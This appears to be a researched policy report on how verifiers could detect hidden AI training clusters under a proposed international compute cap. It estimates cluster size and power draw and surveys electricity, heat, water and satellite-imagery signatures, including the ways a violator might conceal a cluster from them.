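# Detecting Undeclared AI Training Clusters Under a Global Compute Cap

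## What a hidden training cluster is and how large it would be

An undeclared AI training cluster is a group of AI chips, in one place or several, that its owner was required to report under a compute cap but did not. A compute cap is an agreement among states that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, or how many chips anyone may hold without oversight. Such an agreement needs a way to detect cheating, because a state that expects its rivals to train in secret has little reason to hold back itself. The difficulty of detection depends largely on how much hardware a forbidden training run needs, since more hardware leaves more to detect.

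Training gives an AI model its abilities. Software runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to reduce that error. A training run is this process from start to finish, and its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it performs. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the total for xAI's model Grok 3 at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a 4 followed by 26 zeros.

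Ordinary computers are too slow for this. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training the later Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. Developers instead use AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium among its examples. A data centre is the group of buildings that houses such chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Since chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia Hopper chip rated at 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

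### Proposed limits

No global compute cap is in force as of December 2026. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Leaders of 21 other countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). None of this limits compute, and neither does the latest proposal, in which OpenAI's leaders ask AI companies to agree on how capable their systems may become (Constantin, 30 November 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter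 than people AI can get*).

Only draft treaties give specific numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, and their limits are correspondingly low. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe these figures as best guesses and accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

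The drafters are concerned about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation, which can be counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have broken the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and by MIRI's count between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Even a much higher cap of 10^26 FLOP would forbid a repeat of Grok 3's training run.

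### Hidden clusters and misused ones

A state could break a cap by running a forbidden job on chips that inspectors know about or on chips that they don't. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates these two cases, as unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If all of it worked on one job at 40% of rated speed, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days and 10^24 in about half an hour. Inspectors know where Colossus 2 is, but they would need logs, software checks or people on site to learn what its chips are doing. With an undeclared cluster, they would first have to find it. Better checks on declared sites would increase a determined violator's need for a hidden one.

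Wasil and colleagues sort ten detection methods by the cooperation that each requires:

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| No access needed | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access needed | Inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers |
| Built into hardware | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden use |

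They label the whole top row "national technical means". In arms control, the term covers only a state's own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception, which doesn't require the observed state's consent.

Detecting hidden clusters depends mostly on the methods in that row. Inspectors can visit a secret site only after other evidence has led them to it, and chips that report their location help only if the hidden cluster contains some that still work. Wasil and colleagues also note that the hardware methods may need more research and that their effectiveness in practice is unknown. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking of chips through the supply chain to work better than searching for secret data centres, though they would do both.

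Every detection method depends on a signature, an observable trace that the cluster leaves, such as heat or a purchase record. A method's detection probability is the chance that it flags an existing hidden cluster within a stated time. Its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites that it flags. The time limit matters because, if a forbidden run lasts 100 days, a method that takes a year to produce an answer can establish guilt only after the run has finished. Wasil and colleagues want warnings that are reliable and that come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

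### The size of the target

Most physical signatures grow with the number of chips, and that number follows from a short formula:

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real training run achieves. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data from memory or from other chips. Berg and Ho assume 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days.

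A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3, would take about 29,000 H100s a hundred days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and delivers 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilization. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip.

Berg and Ho put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, which is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 38 megawatts (MW) for the cluster. That equals the demand of some 38,000 US homes, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies roughly a million. The 38 MW estimate is probably low. Adding the 10% that Berg and Ho allow for cooling and other losses brings it to 41 MW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* implies a higher figure. It attributes only about 40% of an AI data centre's power to the chips, with the rest going to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses.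 An H100 itself uses about 700 watts, so each chip would account for 1.75 kilowatts and the site for about 51 MW. However, the 40% share describes the newest large facilities at peak operation and may not fit a plainer one.

Scaled up to Grok 3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives about 116,000 chips and 150 MW. That power is at the upper end of the 100 to 150 MW that a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found was needed to train a leading model, according to Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*.

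At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the cluster would be a hundred times smaller. The violator would need about 290 H100s, which fit into fewer than forty servers and draw 0.4 MW. MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 chips implies a cost of about $9 million, compared with about $900 million for the larger cluster. Many firms and universities could afford the smaller cluster, but only a state or a very large company could easily afford the larger one.

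Newer chips and longer training runs would make the hidden cluster smaller still. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 H100s per chip on average. The table uses that speed and, for power, assumes a chip three years more advanced than the H100 at the rate of improvement discussed below.

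| Run | Chip | Length | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 100 days | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 300 days | 9,600 | 13 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | Newer chip | 100 days | 11,600 | 14 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | Newer chip | 300 days | 3,900 | 4.6 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | H100 | 100 days | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Newer chip | 300 days | 39 | 0.05 MW |

The 10^26 run on H100s consumes about 90 gigawatt-hours whether it lasts 100 days or 300. Stretching it to 300 days lowers the power draw, but it also gives an insider three times as long to reveal the project, and other developers may have moved on to newer models by the time it finishes. Splitting the chips among several sites makes each site smaller without changing the total, but it adds network traffic between them.

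The number of chips a run needs also depends on its number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Berg and Ho include this doubling in their estimates. A run that can use 8-bit arithmetic throughout needs half the chips in the table. The same factor explains why Scher and colleagues say in the MIRI draft that 16 H100s need around one week for 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need 18 days; a week corresponds to half of the rated speed in 8-bit. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 16 chips two years at the faster rate and five years at the slower one. The draft's hardware limit therefore supports its training limit, because a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to break the ban in a useful time, as long as it works alone.

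### How the target shrinks

All these sizes assume a fixed number of operations on a given year's hardware. Hardware energy efficiency improves fairly steadily, by roughly 40% a year according to both Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and its 2026 overview of energy use. A run of constant size therefore needs about 29% less power with each year's chips. It also gets cheaper, since Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

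Better software has a larger but much less certain effect. Improved algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The usual estimate in 2024 was that the number of operations needed fell threefold each year, and several later estimates are close to that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of running models at a given benchmark score and separates the effect of algorithms from that of cheaper hardware.

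Other recent estimates are far higher. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and settles on about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. For each capability level, it takes the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model and fits a line to the decline. It then averages the slopes using subjective weights. Catch-up progress is arguably the right measure, since a secret project could well aim at abilities that somebody else has already demonstrated. But each line in this kind of analysis is fitted to only a handful of models, and the Epoch AI newsletter cites a case where the method yields an absurd 30,000 times a year.

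The spread matters a great deal for detection. Suppose that some capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, hence 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Two years later the same capability would need:

| Yearly fall in computation | H100-equivalents | Power with newer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7,200 | 4.8 MW |
| 3 times | 3,200 | 2.1 MW |
| 10 times | 290 | 0.2 MW |
| 50 times | 12 | 0.008 MW |

If the compute needed for the same work falls tenfold a year, then within two years a cluster the size of the small one in the worked example could do the work of the large one. If it falls fiftyfold a year, a cluster below MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could do that work by then, and inspectors would have no right to ask about it.

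The decline may be slower under a cap. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that pay off more as training runs grow. In one set of experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If a cap stopped runs from growing, part of this gain would stop too. Another part of the progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation would remain possible for as long as strong models are in circulation, and the MIRI drafters accept that nobody can recall models whose parameters are already public. A treaty could also slow progress by restricting research into better algorithms. The MIRI draft does this because, even if algorithms became only three times more efficient each year,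 the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink threefold each year too, until it reached ordinary consumer computers. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would fall below two within two years.

How easily a violation could be found depends first on where the cap is set, and only then on the quality of the satellites, meters and informants. A lower cap is safer but harder to enforce. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, searchers would be looking for tens of thousands of chips with the electricity demand of a town, but all smaller runs would be legal, and software progress would make those runs more capable each year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves a wider margin of safety, but searchers would have to find a few hundred chips that draw less power than many office buildings. MIRI's draft takes the second approach and lets its technical body tighten the thresholds at short notice if progress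 outruns them, which would make the clusters that searchers need to find smaller still.

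## Electricity supply and waste heat

A training cluster uses electricity day and night and releases nearly all of it as heat. In the worked example, the 10^26 FLOP run needs about 38 MW for 100 days and the 10^24 FLOP run about 0.4 MW. How much an outsider can learn from electricity use and heat depends on where along the supply they can measure and how many innocent sites use as much power.

### From the generator to the chip

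Electricity travels from a power station along a high-voltage transmission line to a substation. Transformers there, or on the site itself, lower the voltage. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents on large computing sites as electrical loads, describes the rest of the path. Medium-voltage cables carry the power to smaller substations around the site. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries bridge short interruptions, and through distribution units to the power supply inside each server.

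| Point on the path | Trace or record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | Output logs, fuel purchases | Generating company, grid operator |
| Transmission line | The line itself, readings of the power flow | Anyone with images of it; grid operator |
| Substation and transformers | Connection file, equipment orders, fast recordings of voltage and current | Grid operator, utility, manufacturers |
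| Site meter | Energy used in each billing interval | Utility, customer |
| Switchboard, UPS and racks | Internal power readings | Site owner |
| Server and chip | Supply current, activity counters | Site owner |

Comparing the electricity a country generates with what its utilities bill for would not reveal even the larger cluster. The US grid loses roughly 5% of its electricity on the way to customers, or about 24 gigawatts on average, which is some 600 times the cluster's demand. Searchers therefore need records of individual sites.

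The connection file is probably the most useful of these. A site that wants tens of megawatts from the grid normally has to apply for them, so the file exists before the chips arrive. Grid operators now ask for more detail because data centres have unexpectedly stopped drawing power from the grid. On 10 July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data-centre load to switch to backup power for hours, and on 22 July 2026 another fault caused about 3,800 MW to switch. Owners of large sites now have to submit computer models of how their equipment will respond to faults. Australia's new rule, in force since 12 November 2026, covers loads above 30 MW that draw their power through electronic converters. It would cover the 38 MW cluster, but not the same run on newer chips, which would draw 14 MW. The file also relies largely on what the owner reports, and in the procedures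 that Cheerla examined, no step compares the submitted model with the site's measured behaviour. A verifier could learn from the file that a large load exists, but not what it is used for.

If the violator is a company, the utility is an independent source of evidence, provided the verifier has legal access to the utility's records. If the violator is a state, the utility and the grid operator probably answer to the same government. According to Wasil and colleagues, foreign verifiers can then either obtain grid data by espionage or measure the grid with their own devices. They can also look for the transmission lines that supply the cluster.

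### The load shape of training

Over days and weeks, a training run draws high, steady power. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) measured the power used by the graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) during a training run. Consumption stayed constant while the model trained, but it dropped quickly whenever the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets the run resume after a failure.

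The power draw of a large training cluster rises and falls over seconds. Thousands of chips each process their share of the data, then exchange results and wait for the slowest to finish before starting again. Power falls during the exchange. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle statistically to study its effect on power grids. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reuses the model and gives its main features as roughly one cycle a second, a computing phase that fills 55–80% of each cycle, and a drop in power of about 30% between computing phases.

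Other reports describe larger swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) cites fluctuations of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. In one of its load profiles, consumption alternates between 50% and 100% of the site's rating every second, and the paper mentions reports of swings from 10% to 100%. For 38 MW of servers, a 30% drop is 11 MW and a 50% drop is 19 MW. On the largest campuses, power can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts within a second when a job starts, fails or saves a checkpoint, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on the joint design of data centres and grids.

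Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, causes smaller fluctuations in power draw than training does, because smaller groups of servers work in step.

Other industries share parts of this pattern. An aluminium smelter runs at nearly constant power around the clock. Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, draw power that fluctuates violently, and Krajacic and colleagues list them with smelters and particle accelerators among the pulsating loads that troubled grids decades ago. So neither a flat load nor a fluctuating one is enough to identify training. A load that stays high for weeks and also pulses about once a second is much more unusual. *From Barrier to Bridge* argues that AI workloads, unlike traditional industrial loads, are internally synchronised on the millisecond scale by design.

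Engineers have observed the pulse from the grid side. Dominion, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia, recorded a year of data with synchrophasors, grid instruments that typically report 30 or 60 times a second. According to Cheerla, the data contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz (Hz), or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem and later traced it to data-centre workloads. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours and came from an area full of data centres. The owner of a facility there confirmed that its UPS units had caused it. Both cases show that computing loads can have measurable effects well outside the building. But both come from the region with the densest known concentration of data centres, where these were an obvious possible cause.

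### What a meter can distinguish

Utilities commonly record a large customer's consumption in intervals of 15 minutes or longer, which completely average out one-second pulses in power draw. Billing data can therefore indicate a site's size but not its purpose, because the high, flat load that remains could equally belong to a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre.

Grid control rooms receive readings every few seconds through a telemetry system called SCADA. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes a way to use these readings to find data centres whose power use rises and falls together. The method measures the largest shared movement in power across a group of substations as a fraction of all movement (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the sum of all eigenvalues). For N independent substations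 the baseline is 1/N, and the value rises towards one as they synchronise. This could help to expose a training run split across several sites. However, the method covers substations already known to serve data centres. A search for unknown sites would have to include ordinary substations, whose loads also rise and fall together because their customers get up, cook and go to bed at similar times.

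A site's response to a grid fault is another clue. When the voltage dips, a computing site may drop off the grid abruptly and return minutes or hours later, and Cheerla notes that monitors spread over a wide area can detect such losses from their effect on voltage. But cryptocurrency mines do this too. The Texas grid operator has analysed 32 events of 100 MW or more since January 2023, of which 28 involved cryptocurrency mining and none involved a traditional data centre. The same site can also respond differently to different dips. One site in Dominion's area shed about 20% of its load during one dip and all of it during a milder one. At best, this clue would distinguish computing from other industry.

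A faster meter at the site's connection would do better. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute power recordings of a data centre that was supposed to run inference but ran a large training job instead. Their software cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for a peak that persists from piece to piece while drifting slowly. The method has to allow for drift because a single overheated chip or congested link can change the pace of a whole run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady pace but only 23% once the pace wandered by 0.4 Hz. The tracking method detected at least 96% at every level of drift, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

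To achieve this, the meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Ordinary billing meters are far too slow, but verifiers could fit a suitable meter to the input cable of an existing building.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The researchers therefore also combined the evidence from a full day, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per site. They tested eight ways an operator might disguise a training run. The most effective disguise they found hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the day-long test still flagged 87% of the runs that used it. In a small experiment, an operator using this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same training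 result.

All the power recordings behind these detection rates are simulated. The training part of the model draws on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. Some legitimate work, such as large batches of inference, may also have a regular cycle and trigger the alarm. Batteries or other storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the load, and an honest operator may have good reason to install them. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a US utility, already limits how much a site's power may fluctuate at these frequencies. A verifier could place the meter on the chips' side of the storage, but that requires access to the site. Access is the main obstacle to this method, because a verifier must find a building before installing a meter even at its power connection.

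Total energy use is less informative than the pulse. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the energy that reaches a site into an approximate number of FLOP, though they expect such coarse estimates to expose only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how loose the conversion becomes when an operator adds secret work to declared work. Their energy limit is:

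hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Estimates of computation from power use are very uncertain because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, which a power meter cannot measure. Hidden work is limited by both the energy and the time left over from declared work, whichever allows less. Calculations from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips indicate that a power record alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a specially constructed schedule did hide 41%. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the bound falls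 to as little as 5.9%.

A fully undeclared site has no declared work to re-run, so a searcher who learned its energy use could estimate its computation only as a range, based on plausible values for the energy used per operation.

### Measurements beside the chip

Sensors next to the hardware give much clearer results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current without contact. The chip was idle for some of that time and otherwise ran inference or trained a small model of 168 million parameters.

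Kimpson fitted a model only to permitted work, here inference and idling, and had it flag anything that looked different. Most detectors of this kind learn from labelled examples of training instead. The software computed 25 statistical features for each five-second window of current and scored how unusual they were. Kimpson used a separate recording of permitted work to set the score above which a window counted as suspicious.

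With a complete reference, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day when short bursts of training interrupted declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of those hours were idle and only about half an hour was declared inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip could still be several an hour.

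The monitor's reliability depended on the reference recordings. When they left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip idled. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, since inspectors would notice at once that something was wrong. The failure could be silent if the operator ran some training while inspectors recorded what they took for permitted work. The monitor could then miss hidden training later and raise no alarm on declared work. In some tests, a few per cent of training in the recording was enough to cause this. The same failure could happen without any cheating if the recording used to fit the model did not match the one used to set the threshold. In one test, only the threshold recording included idling, and the monitor missed all 188 bursts.

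Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly run known training jobs to check that the monitor responds. Even then, an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

This method can be used at declared sites, or at a suspect site once inspectors are inside, but it does not help to find a hidden cluster. The coil has to be on the power supply of a chip that inspectors can reach, the owner has to declare what the chip does, and somebody has to have recorded that work honestly beforehand. The experiment also covered only one chip, not a cluster of thousands.

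### How large a site must be to stand out

From outside a site, searchers can mostly judge only how much power it uses. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, which they consider too little to help find secret data centres. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used in the worked example, 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. The table compares these clusters with other electricity users, based on typical figures of 3.5 kilowatt-hours to desalinate a cubic metre of water and 14 kilowatt-hours to produce a kilogram of aluminium.

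| Cluster | Power | A user of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 290 H100s | 0.4 MW | Large supermarket |
| 5,000 H100s | 6 MW | Ordinary data centre |
| 29,000 H100s | 38 MW | Desalination plant producing 260,000 cubic metres a day |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | Aluminium smelter producing 80,000 tonnes a year |

Other data centres provide the most cover for an undeclared cluster. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. That number is almost certainly too low by now, since *From Barrier to Bridge* puts new AI training campuses at between 300 MW and 10 gigawatts. Krajacic and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency figure of more than 11,000 data centres of all sizes in early 2024. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* puts total data centre consumption that year at about 415 terawatt-hours, which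 is an average of 47 gigawatts, or a little over 4 MW per site. Sites vary widely, but that average means a cluster of 5,000 H100s would look much like any other data centre on an electricity bill.

In the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring by cluster size. They consider it very useful for foreign verifiers at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no rating at 1,000 or below. For a government searching its own territory, they rate it only somewhat useful even at the largest sizes. These ratings, which are judgements rather than test results, place the limit somewhere between 1.3 and 13 MW. Scher and Thiergart's verdict on 6 MW would put it in the upper part of that range.

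For sites above that limit, searchers can work by elimination. Very large loads need transmission lines and substations, and Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines to smelters and desalination plants. Burying a line takes a long time, and the digging would be visible. Verifiers could list every site with a heavy supply, match each to a known purpose and visit the doubtful ones. The draft even suggests inspecting all aluminium smelters, in case somebody has secretly converted one.

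Detecting clusters by their power demand works reasonably well for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, unless the violator uses newer chips and spreads the training over 300 days, which reduces the demand to that of an average data centre. Power demand is practically useless for detecting violations of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### Sites with their own power

Some large clusters would not appear in grid records. Wasil and colleagues write that energy monitoring could miss a data centre inside a power plant, because the electricity never passes through a customer's meter. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100, each producing from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily.

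Generating electricity on site leaves evidence in fuel use and extra heat. A gas-fired generator that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity has to burn 95 MW of gas to supply 38 MW. That is more than 200,000 cubic metres a day, so the gas supplier, rather than the electricity company, has a record of the site's energy use. The generator also gives off 57 MW of heat, so searchers would be looking for two and a half times as much heat as the chips alone produce. A nuclear or hydroelectric plant has no daily fuel deliveries, so searchers would have to compare its known capacity with the power it sends out.

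Existing industrial sites pose a similar problem. A smelter with a 400 MW supply could divert 38 MW to computing without any new line or substation. At 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it would then produce about 65 tonnes less aluminium a day, so comparing its electricity use with its metal shipments might reveal the gap. Wasil and colleagues cite economic work that used the same reasoning to argue that China's reported growth was exaggerated, by comparing it with the country's energy consumption. For a single factory, the check works only if the verifier has honest production figures and the plant's efficiency is stable enough for a gap of about 10% to stand out.

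### Where the heat goes

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, because chips store almost no energy and send out very little in their signals. A cluster that draws 38 MW therefore gives off about 38 MW of heat, and its cooling equipment adds some more. Better cooling can reduce the power needed to remove this heat, but not the heat from the cluster itself.

In an air-cooled data centre, fans blow air over metal fins attached to the chips. The warm air either leaves the building directly or passes its heat to water, which carries the heat to equipment outdoors. If the air warms by 15°C, removing 38 MW of heat takes about 2,100 cubic metres of air a second, nearly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

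Liquid cooling brings water or another fluid to a metal plate on the chip. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so 0.6 cubic metres of water a second would remove the same amount of heat. This makes the equipment inside the building more compact, but the liquid still has to release its heat to the surroundings, usually through large radiators with fans or through cooling towers. Some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, which might help to distinguish them from ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this sign is reliable, because some H100s are air-cooled and a state could probably hide the difference in cooling equipment.

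Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, so water use provides another record. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. If a 38 MW cluster removed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 1,400 cubic metres a day, as much as about 1,200 US households use. A water company would notice such a customer, and a site with its own wells might need a permit. The 0.4 MW cluster would evaporate only about 14 cubic metres a day. High water use supports a suspicion, but a site can't be cleared because it uses little water, since radiators with fans need hardly any.

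The source of the heat is also hard to identify from its temperature. Warm air from servers is about the same temperature as warm air from many other buildings, though far cooler than furnace exhaust. Whether a thermal camera can detect it depends on how concentrated it is where it leaves the building.

Burying the cluster changes where the heat comes out but doesn't remove it, because rock conducts heat poorly. If a round cavern 40 metres across in granite had walls 30°C warmer than the surrounding rock, the rock would absorb an average of about 150 kilowatts over a 100-day run, or 0.4% of the heat the larger cluster produces. Air shafts or water pipes would have to carry the rest to the surface or into a body of water.

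Waste heat is harder to detect when a site releases it into water. The same 38 MW enters the environment, but a large lake or the sea can spread it so widely that the temperature change is smaller than natural day-to-day variation. Wasil and colleagues list pumping heat into a large body of water as a way a site could escape thermal detection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect imagery and similar methods to struggle with underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centres.

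## Satellite and aerial images

The equipment that cools a large data centre sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight, and several companies sell them to the public. Analysts have used them successfully to check sites whose location they already knew. There is much less evidence on how well they work when analysts must search a whole country for an unannounced site.

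### How Epoch AI tracks known sites

The most detailed public account of the method is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which accompanies a database of large AI data centres. The researchers choose where to look mainly by reading company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. They learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they scanned images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They find other sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

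The researchers then follow construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free, frequent images in which each pixel is 10 metres across, which is enough to tell when land was cleared and roofs were finished. To see details of the equipment, the researchers buy sharper images or pay a company to take new ones.

A data centre's equipment distinguishes it from other large buildings. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by an image analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, describes these features in more detail. Most of the features are visible at 50 centimetres per pixel.

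| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have loading areas and trucks along their edges |
| Cooling towers | Blocks topped by a few large fans | Other large buildings have them too |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans, clear only in images sharper than 30 centimetres | So do hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
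| Backup generators | Narrow boxes without fans, in regular rows beside the hall | Some sites have few of them |
| Substation | Grey slab with steel frames, transformers and cables | It may serve a neighbour; in China and the Gulf it may be indoors |

From the cooling units, Epoch AI estimates the site's power. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

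IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and their network draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

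One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. Each fan can therefore remove about 15 MW of heat. Three such fans could remove all the heat from the 38 MW cluster in the worked example, so the outdoor equipment that would reveal a 10^26 FLOP run could be quite small.

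The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, but in practice the errors have been smaller. The model came very close in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had some other figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these comparison figures, so it may do worse at new sites. Epoch AI's further analysis puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a true value of 38 MW, that means an estimate between 27 and 53 MW.

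Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre poses a different problem because it can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

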